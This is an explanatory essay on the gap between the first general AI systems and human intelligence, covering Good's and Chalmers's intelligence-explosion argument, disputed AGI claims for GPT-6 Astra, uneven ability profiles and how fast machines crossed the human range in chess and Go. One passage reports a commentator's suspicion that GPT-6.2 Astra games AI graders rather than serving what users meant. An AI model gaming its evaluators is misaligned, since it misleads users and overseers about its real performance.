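# How far the first general AI systems would exceed human intelligence, and whether they must learn on their own to do so

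## The three questions and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at least as well as a median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far above human ability across nearly all tasks. Since the 1960s, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about how far apart the two are, and in particular whether machines would stay near the human level for a while or far exceed it almost at once. For most of that time, they had no example of a general system. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, told reporters that the "AGI era" had begun.

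The debate concerns three questions. How far would the first general AI systems exceed human intelligence? Can people directly design a machine much more capable than themselves? And does exceeding human intelligence require a system that keeps learning on its own?

These questions are separate, though they are easy to confuse. If engineers train a system once on an enormous body of material and then freeze it, it learns nothing more but could still outperform every human expert. A dog learns throughout its life but never learns algebra, and a household robot could pick up a new chore every week while remaining less capable than most adults. The question about design doesn't settle the other two either. People who can't write a superhuman program line by line might still set up a training process that produces one.

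"Learning on its own" can mean learning without human examples or continuing to learn while in use. A program that teaches itself Go by playing against copies of itself, and then stops changing, does only the first. An office assistant that starts with only what human examples taught it, but adapts to its employer month after month, does the second.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version of it

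In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion". He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes the passage and rebuilds the argument with explicit premises.

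Chalmers spells out a step in Good's argument. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design something better than the best machine people can design. If people designed the first such machine, it can design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. The argument therefore starts from a machine that is already better than any person at designing machines. It does not explain how people of ordinary ability build that machine, and it leaves open whether the machine would be slightly or enormously better than its makers.

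To separate these steps Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
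4. Therefore, AI++ will exist before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The timing is deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half.

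Good's reasoning supports only premise 3, and only if gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design successors (the proportionality thesis). It doesn't support premise 2, because a machine of average human intelligence is no better at design than the people who made it. For premise 2, Chalmers relies on extendible methods, which produce intelligent systems and can easily be improved to produce more intelligent ones.

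To keep the argument manageable, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone and does not count speed. The first choice sets aside the objection that a machine might act intelligently without understanding or consciousness. Under the second, a machine that thinks the same thoughts a thousand times faster is no more intelligent than before. Others do count speed, and this difference affects estimates of how far a machine exceeds human intelligence.

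### Above whom?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest recent definitions. It uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, which excludes systems such as AlphaGo that are superhuman in a single domain.

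They illustrate this with a contest between an ASI and tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts work on a single problem for ten years, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of years of expert labour. The ASI must reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology and culture of 2010, because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without this limit, the standard for "better than people" would keep rising, and a sufficiently well-equipped team could always win by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer.

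Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test, which counts a system as an ASI only if adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to its general ability. They don't adopt this test, partly because people who use AI to amplify their own abilities might remain useful partners to systems far above human level.

Whether a system is above "human level" depends on which of these thresholds is used. An imaginary system that equals the leading specialist in every field would be far better than the median person at nearly everything, but only level with the best expert in any one field. A single copy of it may well do worse than a research institute that has a decade to spend on one problem.

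Authors also use different names for this imaginary system. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of a 2025 essay, Anthony Aguirre calls it "full" AGI and reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform collective human expertise. Genewein and colleagues place it beyond AGI and treat it as arguably a form of superintelligence, though it falls short of their own threshold for ASI. Two people may therefore expect the same machine even if one predicts that the first AGI will be only slightly better than people and the other predicts that it will be far better. Aguirre adds that no human has ever met the "full" standard, since nobody is a top expert in everything. A system that met it would have the breadth of a large organisation, even if it could not do as much work.

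### Why "twice as intelligent" has no fixed meaning

A comparison also needs a unit of measurement. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007, the Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as background for their definitions. The score adds up the rewards an agent can expect to collect across every task that a computer program could describe, giving simpler tasks more weight. Each task has rules for how the situation responds to the agent's actions and a reward for doing well. A task is simpler if a shorter program can describe it, and each additional bit in the shortest such program halves the task's weight. The agent with the highest possible score is a mathematical ideal that Hutter named AIXI, and every other agent falls below it on a continuous scale.

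This is an attractive picture of general intelligence, but the score is incomputable, and so is AIXI. The weights also depend on the programming language (strictly, the universal machine) used to measure program length. Theorists often dismiss this dependence because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another, but Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice may matter in practice. Changing the language could even reverse the ranking of two systems with different strengths.

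AIXI also differs from present-day AI models in that it is a learning algorithm. It starts out not knowing how its environment works and collects reward while it learns. As Genewein and colleagues point out, its counterpart is a network's architecture together with its training procedure, scored over a whole lifetime of learning. A finished model, by contrast, may have a great deal of skill but little capacity left to acquire more.

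Even if someone produced an agreed list of tasks and a score, "twice as intelligent" would still be a problem, because one can stretch or squeeze a scale without changing the order of the things on it. Imagine three systems that solve 80, 90 and 95 per cent of a set of problems. Measured by problems solved, the improvements are ten points and then five, so progress is slowing down. Measured by failures, the figures are 20, 10 and 5 per hundred, so each system is twice as good as the one before. Measured by successes per failure, the figures are 4, 9 and 19, so progress is speeding up. All three measures are correct and rank the systems in the same order.

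Chalmers's AI+ requires only a ranking, in which the machine comes above the most intelligent human. AI++ compares the distance from mouse to human with the distance from human to machine, so it depends on the scale. Chalmers acknowledges this and assumes for simplicity that some measure assigns a value to every system. The DeepMind contest avoids much of the difficulty by counting experts, years and problems, which do have units. It is cruder than a universal score, but we can at least imagine checking whether a machine has passed.

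### How builders make a current model

The debate centres on large language models, which developers build in stages. They start with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training software feeds the network human-written text and has it repeatedly predict the next word. After each prediction, the software adjusts the weights to make the word that actually followed a little more probable. Good prediction takes more than grammar. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that it also takes considerable knowledge of the world, and that this is why a system trained only to predict words can do so many other things.

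Reinforcement learning comes next. The system makes attempts at a task, such as writing a computer program or a mathematical proof, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score often comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite that runs the program. At this stage the system is no longer copying a human answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model behind the September claims, credits the model to work on prediction training, reinforcement learning and alignment (training that keeps a model within its users' intentions).

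Builders can also get better answers after training has ended by letting the model do more computation on each problem, typically by writing out long reasoning before it replies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* measures this effect on a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. With a standard interface, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at its low reasoning setting, 38.6 at medium, 54.8 at high and 62.7 at maximum. A higher setting did not always raise the score, since Astra scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning set to "none", well above its result at "low".

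A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so anything it seems to learn then is kept outside the network, in the text of the conversation or in stored notes. Such notes can still improve results considerably. When ARC Prize switched to an interface that let Astra carry its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and condensed long conversations, the score at maximum effort rose from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent with no change to the weights. Genewein and colleagues nonetheless list continual learning, which is lasting improvement from new experience after the main training has ended, among the clear practical weaknesses of today's models, along with very long tasks and robust planning.

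The word "design" also only partly fits this recipe. People choose the architecture, the data and the scoring rules, but nobody directly programs the abilities that emerge. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, traces this approach to Alan Turing in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. By his account, Turing proposed in 1950 to build a "child machine" and teach it with rewards and punishments, because no programmer could list all the rules for answering questions.

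### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch briefing, Brockman said that people might one day look back on it as the arrival of AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, but that doesn't make Huang wrong. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (AGI Society,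 2026) makes the more serious complaint that neither executive named a definition, a test or a threshold.

OpenAI's charter, quoted by Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects, in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI also uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans it means, and smarter at what. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales takes AGI to mean matching all human cognitive capabilities, and expects to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot.

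ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's results on ARC Prize's games were excellent, but the organization declined to call the model AGI because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and the real world has neither. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was also impressed but wanted to see progress on ten tasks from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had completed any of them. Marcus and Brundage regard success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* replies that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and that critics keep moving the threshold for AGI in that direction.

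Agüera y Arcas would date AGI years earlier. Musser reports his view that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On this view, AGI arrived with the first machines that mastered language. Joscha Bach, who helped establish AGI as a research field, thinks it has not arrived, because a truly intelligent system would learn far better than people do from far less reading.

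Bach's standard concerns how a system learns, which also came up in the Stratechery conversation with Brockman. The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman answered that whether memories are stored in the weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the whole system adapts to its user. Part of the disagreement here over the word "AGI" is about whether continual learning is necessary, and no definition will resolve that.

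The claim for Astra is stronger on the median-person definition than its critics allow. That definition requires only most cognitive tasks, so Walsh's eight-year-old could beat Astra at a few without refuting the claim. ARC Prize also allows a direct comparison with ordinary people. It tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra, with the interface that preserved its reasoning, needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. A similar comparison is missing for the rest of cognitive work. OpenAI reports 97.6 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, but gives no median-person score for either.

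## Uneven abilities and the first general system

Current models do some things far better than most people and other things worse. According to one argument, this unevenness means that the first general system will be far above the human level in most of its abilities. A system counts as general only once its weakest important ability reaches the human level, and its other abilities keep improving in the meantime. If this is right, no machine will ever merely match people in every ability.

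Genewein and colleagues similarly conclude in one sentence that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks, because current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. They assume less than the weakest-ability argument does, because their standard of "most cognitive tasks" is less strict and a system could meet it with several weaknesses left. They also don't say how far the system would exceed people on its better tasks, whereas the weakest-ability argument gives a numerical estimate under some assumptions about growth.

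### A worked example

Suppose a system has five abilities, and the median person scores 1 in each. The system scores 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.125, and each score doubles every year. After three years, the weakest ability reaches 1 and the others reach 32, 16, 8 and 4. The geometric mean of the five scores (the fifth root of their product) rises from 0.87, a little below the median person's 1, to about 7.

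The speed of growth does not change this result, because the surplus comes entirely from how uneven the abilities are at the start. If every ability doubled monthly, the system would reach the same scores in three months. Equal growth preserves the ratios between abilities, so an ability that starts out 32 times as high as the weakest is still 32 times as high when the weakest reaches 1.

Builders could instead concentrate on the weakest ability, so that it grows eightfold a year while the others still double. After one year the scores would be 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, with a mean of only about 2.3. If they stopped work on the three strongest abilities and improved only the other two, the system would become general at 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of about 1.5.

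The weakest ability could also improve more slowly than the others. If it grew by 50% a year while the others doubled, it would take just over five years to reach 1. By then the strongest ability would be at about 140 and the mean at about 23.

The same starting profile can therefore produce a first general system with a mean anywhere from 1.5 to 23, depending on how hard the last ability is to improve. It could improve quickly, because companies have a strong incentive to fix whatever stops customers from using their product. But the ability still missing at the end may well be the one that nobody knows how to build.

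### What the multiples can and cannot mean

Saying that a machine has seven times the median person's ability requires a unit and a zero point. Pages read per hour and tasks finished per day have both, but most abilities don't. The size of the machine's lead also varies widely between abilities. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, contrasts multiplication, where computers beat people by an enormous factor, with chess. The best chess program beats the best player almost every time, but when computers analyse the opening at length, they mostly choose moves that people have played for decades. Machines were still behind people at the time in open-ended work such as writing a novel. The essay leaves open whether this pattern was temporary or whether complex problems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. If returns do diminish, an ability could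 not keep doubling as the example assumes.

Percentage scores on tests are a poor measure of how many times better a machine is than a person. If the median person gets half the questions right, no machine can score more than twice as well. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median person presumably gets none right, so a single correct answer would make a machine infinitely many times better.

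The choice of scale also affects the size of the surplus, but not the date when the system becomes general. In the worked example, replacing every score with its square root lowers the final mean from 7 to 2.6 but leaves the threshold score of 1 unchanged.

Even the timing assumes that the same test can be used to compare machines and people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as an open question. A task adapted from a human intelligence test may measure something else in a machine, and the result may depend on the memory, tools and instructions the tester provides. The example is therefore best read as showing that the surplus grows when abilities are more uneven and shrinks with targeted work on weaknesses, but not by how much.

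### Measuring the profile

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measured AI systems on each of ten broad abilities, using adapted human tests. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human cognition behind most modern IQ tests. The standard is a well-educated adult, which is higher than the median person. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

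| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores stop at the human standard, so they measure how far a system falls short of that standard but not how far it exceeds it. A system that had just mastered school mathematics and one that proved new theorems could both get 10. Abilities also improved unevenly between the two models. Reasoning went from 0 to 7 and mathematics from 4 to 10, while long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience, stayed at 0.

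*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives more support to the equal-growth version. It estimated eight abilities in a newer set of systems, among which two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall level. Memory for facts and meanings, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning, instrumental reasoning (finding means to an end) and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) were among the weakest. The order of abilities was largely the same across systems, and the profiles differed mainly in height. Because the estimates are logarithmic, a higher profile of the same shape means that every ability is larger by roughly the same factor, as equal growth would produce. But the study compares different systems rather than one line of models over time, and developers who train on similar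 material may end up with similar weaknesses.

Even a score for a single ability hides variation. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. A small change in phrasing or formatting may determine whether the answer is right. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists another form of unevenness, a sudden collapse in accuracy once problems pass a certain level of complexity. A system with an average planning score of 1 might therefore plan some things brilliantly and fail at others that most adults can manage. If "weakest ability" means the worst of these gaps, a general system will take longer to arrive and will have a larger surplus when it does.

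### Knowledge and guessing in late 2026

The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-5, but their abilities are still very uneven. In addition to GPT-6 Astra's 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, the AGI Society lists 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of complex technical tasks. The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores can't simply be ranked. Relative to ordinary people, the gap between the models' abilities in mathematics and office work is probably wider than the percentages suggest, because most adults could do some of the office work.

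*AA-Omniscience* allows a cleaner comparison because it uses the same 6,000 questions, on 42 topics, to test both a model's factual recall and its recognition of gaps in its knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate", in effect a guessing rate, is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of partially or not at all.

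The most accurate model also guesses often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79 per cent accuracy and a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 67. These figures imply about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, and a guessing rate of roughly 57 per cent on the 21 it did not get right. GPT-6.2 Astra, second in accuracy, has a guessing rate of 59 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

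Google's models answer fewer questions correctly, but they also guess far less often. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon answers 58 per cent of questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 11 per cent, so it gives about five wrong answers per hundred questions. Its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, answers 48 per cent correctly and has a guessing rate of 4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both at 50 per cent.

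A model's ability to avoid guessing is evidently separate from how much it knows. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest guessing rates on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 8 per cent. The rate also varies with a single model's settings. Carbon's is 4 per cent at medium reasoning effort and 11 per cent at high.

A weak ability can get worse while the average improves, but it can also improve quickly when developers manage to fix it. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the guessing rate rose from 50 to 59 per cent and coding did not improve, even though Artificial Analysis found a gain of five points on its Intelligence Index, an overall score made up of nine tests. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits that model's gains to less hallucination and better work as an agent, and puts it 23 points above Google's previous model outside its lighter Flash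 line.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

The weakest-ability argument assumes that strengths can't offset a serious weakness. If they can, a system may count as general much earlier, before it has had time to build up a surplus. In the worked example, the ordinary average of the five starting scores is 1.5, which puts the system above the median person from the first day. The geometric mean reaches 1 in about ten weeks, while the lowest score takes three years. DeepMind's "most tasks" standard gives a result closer to the early dates, since three of the five abilities start at 1 or above.

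*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied the same idea to GPT-5's scores on ten abilities, using a total of 58 rather than 57. It uses a range of averages, from the arithmetic mean, in which strengths fully offset weaknesses, to stricter ones in which a very low score pulls down the average sharply. GPT-5 gets 58 by the arithmetic mean, 16 by the geometric mean and 0 by the harmonic mean, the strictest of the three. The paper combines results across the whole range into a single score of 24.

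The score of 16 depends heavily on how a zero is handled, however. A geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with one point out of a hundred would raise the result to about 39. In a more informative simulation, improving only memory storage, from 0 to 30 out of 100, would raise the geometric mean from 16 to the mid-fifties. A system can therefore look far from general on a strict measure and come much closer with a single improvement.

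Whether a system can legitimately compensate for a weakness depends partly on whether one is testing abilities or results. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities so that a system can't hide a weakness by solving the task another way. An employer may care only that the work gets done, in which case an assistant with no lasting memory can make up for it by keeping good notes. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, regards long context windows (the text a model can take in at once) and external retrieval as ways to "fake persistence". Several models can also make up for one another's weaknesses, so *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* proposes combining their strengths. But the best results of different models describe a single system only if someone has joined the models into one. The AGI Society makes this point about OpenAI, whose announced solution to the Navier–Stokes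 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

In some work, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, gives a response credit only if it meets every criterion that experts set for the task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September, at 33.2 per cent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In such work, the weakest ability limits how useful a system is, so the strict rule describes its usefulness well.

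### Whether the missing ability matters most

Reynolds also objects to giving every ability the same weight. A system with 90 per cent for processing speed and zero for memory storage would get nine points for speed, but a system that cannot retain anything new may not be generally intelligent. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about judgment. He credits GPT-6.2 Astra with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what its user wanted.

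This objection makes the surplus less impressive. In the worked example, the system becomes general with four abilities far above the human level and one exactly at it. If every worthwhile project depends on that last ability, such as judging which problem to work on, the system may achieve little more than a median person despite its mean of 7. On projects that need only the other four, it would be far ahead even before it became general.

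Defining a general system also requires choosing which abilities to include. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a taxonomy of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not the body. If the list includes ordinary housework, the weakest ability may be very weak. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which found that robots succeed at 12 per cent of real household tasks. The first general system could therefore be many years more advanced in mathematics if the definition includes housework than if it covers only cognitive abilities.

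### Whether tests overstate the strengths

The surplus would also be smaller if test scores overstate the models' abilities. Developers know which tests the public watches, and they often publish the results themselves. Fortune reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) that OpenAI raised some of GPT-6 Astra's figures and kept changing others after the launch. Mowshowitz suspects a deeper problem, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant.

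Overall scores also depend on which tests go into them. At the end of September, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. In October, the firm introduced a version with two new tests and three upgraded ones. On that version, GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 and Argon 50, a lead of about seven points.

There is little evidence that models do well on AA-Omniscience because they have seen the questions before. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average. This result applies only to factual knowledge, because a test of recall doesn't measure whether a model will use its knowledge sensibly at work.

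Test scores would have to overstate the system's strengths badly for the surplus to disappear. Suppose the four stronger abilities in the worked example were half as large as measured, while the score for the weakest was accurate. The system would become general at 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, with a geometric mean of 4 instead of 7. Tests can also err in the other direction, as when a poor interface makes a weakness look worse than it is.

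### People are uneven too

A strict rule that required the median in every ability would deny general intelligence to most people. Only about half of people reach the median in any one ability, so at most half could reach it in all ten of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use. If the ten varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would do so. The true share must be higher because, as Fourati points out, people who do well in one ability tend to do well in others.

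Gaps in people's abilities seem to be smaller and easier to manage than gaps in a model's. Few healthy adults are excellent at mathematics but unable to remember anything new. People are far from perfectly calibrated, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that they typically know the limits of their competence better than current models do. The guessing rates of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fit that description of current models, but Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4 per cent does not, at least for factual questions.

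A fairer rule would require every important ability to reach at least the bottom of the ordinary human range, rather than the median. If half the median were enough, the system in the worked example would qualify after two years instead of three, with scores of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 0.5 and a geometric mean of about 3.5.

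## How wide the human range is and how fast machines cross it

How long a machine takes to go from the bottom of the ordinary human range to the top depends largely on how wide that range is. If it takes decades, society will live for a long time with general systems no better than mediocre workers, but if it takes weeks, the first general system anyone notices may already be better than the best people.

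### The argument that people occupy a narrow band

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, draws two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The second also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines. It places the two people at almost the same point and continues far beyond them. Yudkowsky's reason is that they have the same brain parts and at most minor genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain has a different design. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he replied that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

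In a TED talk excerpted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the scale to forecast AI progress. He expected that it would take many years of hard work to get AI to the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. He expected AI to surpass Ed Witten, a leading physicist, a few moments after that.

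Neuron counts give the picture some support. A mouse has about 75 million neurons and a person about 85 billion. Human brain size has a standard deviation of about 10 per cent, so we can measure the distance between species in steps of 10 per cent. A mouse is about 74 steps below a person, and a chimpanzee, whose brain is roughly a third the size of ours, is about 12 below. Nearly all people lie within three steps of the average, so the human range covers about six. But the correlation between brain size and intelligence in people is only about a third, so this comparison is better evidence about hardware than about performance.

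Bostrom's forecast also depends on the assumption that if two brains have nearly the same design, engineers who can build a machine as smart as the duller one need little extra work to match the smarter one.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, rejects that assumption in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She accepts that human brains are very similar, but argues that the smartest people may just be better copies of a shared design. She compares them to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. An inventor whose home-made car is almost as fast as the slowest of them might expect it to reach high speeds soon. But the slow rocket car, unlike the inventor's, already contains nearly all the design work for a fast car and only needs an afternoon's repair to a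 broken fuel tank.

Grace's most extreme example is a dead brain, which can closely resemble a living one. Machines surpassed dead people long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that they would soon surpass living people. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, but said that unintelligent and intelligent brains must also differ in important ways that don't show in their overall structure.

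She also explains why people would differ even if intelligence were extremely hard to improve. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. In the simplest textbook model, each child has on average *U* new harmful mutations, and each mutation lowers reproductive success by a fraction *s*. The population settles at an average of *U/s* mutations per person, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of *U/s*. As an invented example, suppose each child has one new mutation on average, and each mutation lowers reproductive success by 1 per cent and IQ by 1.5 points. People would then carry 100 mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so IQ would have a standard deviation of 15 points, the value that most IQ tests use. Mutation and selection alone can therefore produce an ordinary-looking spread, and the formula does not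 depend on how hard it is to design a better brain.

The spread among people is therefore weak evidence about engineering. Grace allows that it would be stronger evidence if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly smarter person. Biology could also provide better evidence. For example, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* suggests that if people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, this would be a sign that scaling up an intelligent system brings large gains.

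The reader who raised the point about electrical activity also asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a single design. Grace doubted it, because it would be strange if even the best AI anyone had built were a broken copy of a good design and easy to fix. The reader's suggestion looks stronger now than it did in 2015, because developers have made large gains by giving similar architectures more data and computation. GPT-6 Astra even had something like an easily fixed defect, since its score on ARC Prize's games rose sharply once an interface let it keep its earlier reasoning.

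Grace and her colleagues also think that the human range is wide when measured by performance instead of anatomy. On most tasks, people range from having no ability at all to being world champion. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by Shockley, in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Entrants are mostly above average already, so the full human range must be wider still. AI Impacts concedes that learning or non-cognitive skills may explain much of these gaps.

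### How long machines took

Measuring the human range in years of engineering avoids arguments about units. For each task, AI Impacts chose a weak human level and a level near the best human performance, then looked up when a machine first reached each.

| Task | Weak human level | Best human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
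| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the clearest scale because a given difference in Elo rating always predicts the same share of points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the human record at 2882, set by Magnus Carlsen. The first complete chess program, from 1957, played at about 800, although the sources for that figure are weak. AI Impacts ends the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. It doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Chess programs therefore spent almost no time below the human range and half a century inside it, which is the reverse of Bostrom's pattern.

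Progress also changed little at the top of the human range. The best chess program gained about 43 Elo points a year until 2006 and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the top program was rated 3558. That is 676 points above Carlsen's record rating, a lead that predicts a score of about 98 out of 100 games, though people and programs earn their ratings mostly in separate pools. The lead is only a third of the Elo gap between Carlsen and a beginner.

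The early data for Go are poorer, because programs rarely entered human tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies partly on informed guesses by the programmer David Fotland, which suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. That October, a version trained only through self-play won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Programs crossed the last part of the human range far faster than the rest. As Scott Alexander recounts in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex), no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one.

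AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) begins the crossing with Arthur Samuel's program, which could easily beat novices and appeared on television in 1956. It ends the crossing with a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of illness.

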